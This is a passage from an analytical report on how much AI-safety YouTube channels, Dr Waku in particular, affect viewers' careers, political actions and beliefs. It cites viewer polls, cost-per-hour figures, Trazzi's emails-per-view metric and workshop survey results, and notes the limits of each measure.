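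Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, suggests that extinction may be a difficult topic to start with. It found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Dr Waku talks about jobs and AI companions as well as catastrophe, so the channel may interest people who would not click on a film about extinction. It is unclear whether those people then stay for the talks on existential risk.

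### Careers and political action

The best-known stories of influence concern Robert Miles. Three people in Abramovitch's poll said his videos led them to work in AI safety. The 2020 survey of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, had similar results. Seventeen respondents had first heard of the movement on a YouTube channel they could name, and nine of them cited Science4All or Monsieur Phi, both French-language channels. A specialised channel can evidently bring people into a field, but these reports come from people who had already joined, and nobody counted the viewers who watched the same videos and did nothing.

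By December 2025 people had watched AI in Context's first documentary for 1.4 million hours, at a cost of about 11 cents an hour including staff time, and its second for 419,000 hours at 39 cents an hour. The team did not have good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed viewers' behaviour. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

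If the range in that guess also applied to Dr Waku, the 6.2 million viewer-minutes estimated earlier (about 103,000 hours) would be equivalent to between 340 and 34,000 hours of reading.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed counting the actions viewers take. His main example is a Siliconversations video from May 2025, *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which showed viewers how to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to at least 2,000 emails from no more than 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which had 1.4 million views. Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it led to many fewer emails. If it led to fewer than 2,000, the rate was below one per 700 views.

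Trazzi thinks this is because the Siliconversations video was entirely about sending an email, whereas a request at the end of a general video is easy to ignore. So he suggested multiplying views by the share that lead to a successful action, alongside Abramovitch's quality weights. He also wanted to give extra credit to original work and videos that fill a gap.

The comparison involves only two videos with different audiences. The first figure counts emails, and one person may have sent more than one. The measure would also undervalue videos whose effects take years. Trazzi acknowledged that a video might be only the first step towards a career change. He thought it made more sense to compare creators who do the same job, because one video may introduce a subject, another may ask for action and a third may inform people already in the field. Dr Waku's expert interviews and introductory talks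 would then need separate comparisons.

### Learning and belief

YouTube shows creators how long people watched, but not whether they understood or believed what they heard. Martin Percy, a film-maker on Messinger's list, comes closer to measuring this with interactive films. At the start and end of his workshops, participants say how important they think the AI revolution will be.

| AI will be as important as | At the start | At the end |
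|---|---|---|
| The internet | About 20% | About 0% |
| The Industrial Revolution | About 70% | About 60% |
| The evolution of humans | About 10% | About 40% |

The shift is large, but there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent a session on AI may give the answer they think the organisers want. Participants came from places such as Cambridge, Cornell and the British Cabinet Office, so they were not typical YouTube viewers. The question was also about AI's importance, so someone could move from "the internet" to "the evolution of humans" while becoming more hopeful about AI.

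A better test would randomly assign people to watch either an AI-risk video or something unrelated, then question both groups again some weeks later. No such experiment on YouTube AI-risk videos from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, so any estimate of how many people's minds Dr Waku has changed would be a guess.

The evidence suggests that a small channel can get people to act. Trazzi describes Siliconversations as relatively unknown when it released the email video. If Dr Waku made a video with the same single purpose and it got 10,000 views, it would produce about 250 emails at the Siliconversations rate, but at most 14 at a rate below one per 700 views. The difference depends on whether the video is built around a request, and perhaps on how willing the regular viewers are to respond.

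Changes in viewers' beliefs would be harder to credit to Dr Waku alone. Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. He said that understanding *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, took him a podcast interview, the full text, videos by Species and AI in Context, and then hours of cutting clips from interviews with Kokotajlo, one of its authors. If many of Dr Waku's 28,600 subscribers learn the same way, the channel may have helped persuade people who would credit Miles or a podcast with convincing them.
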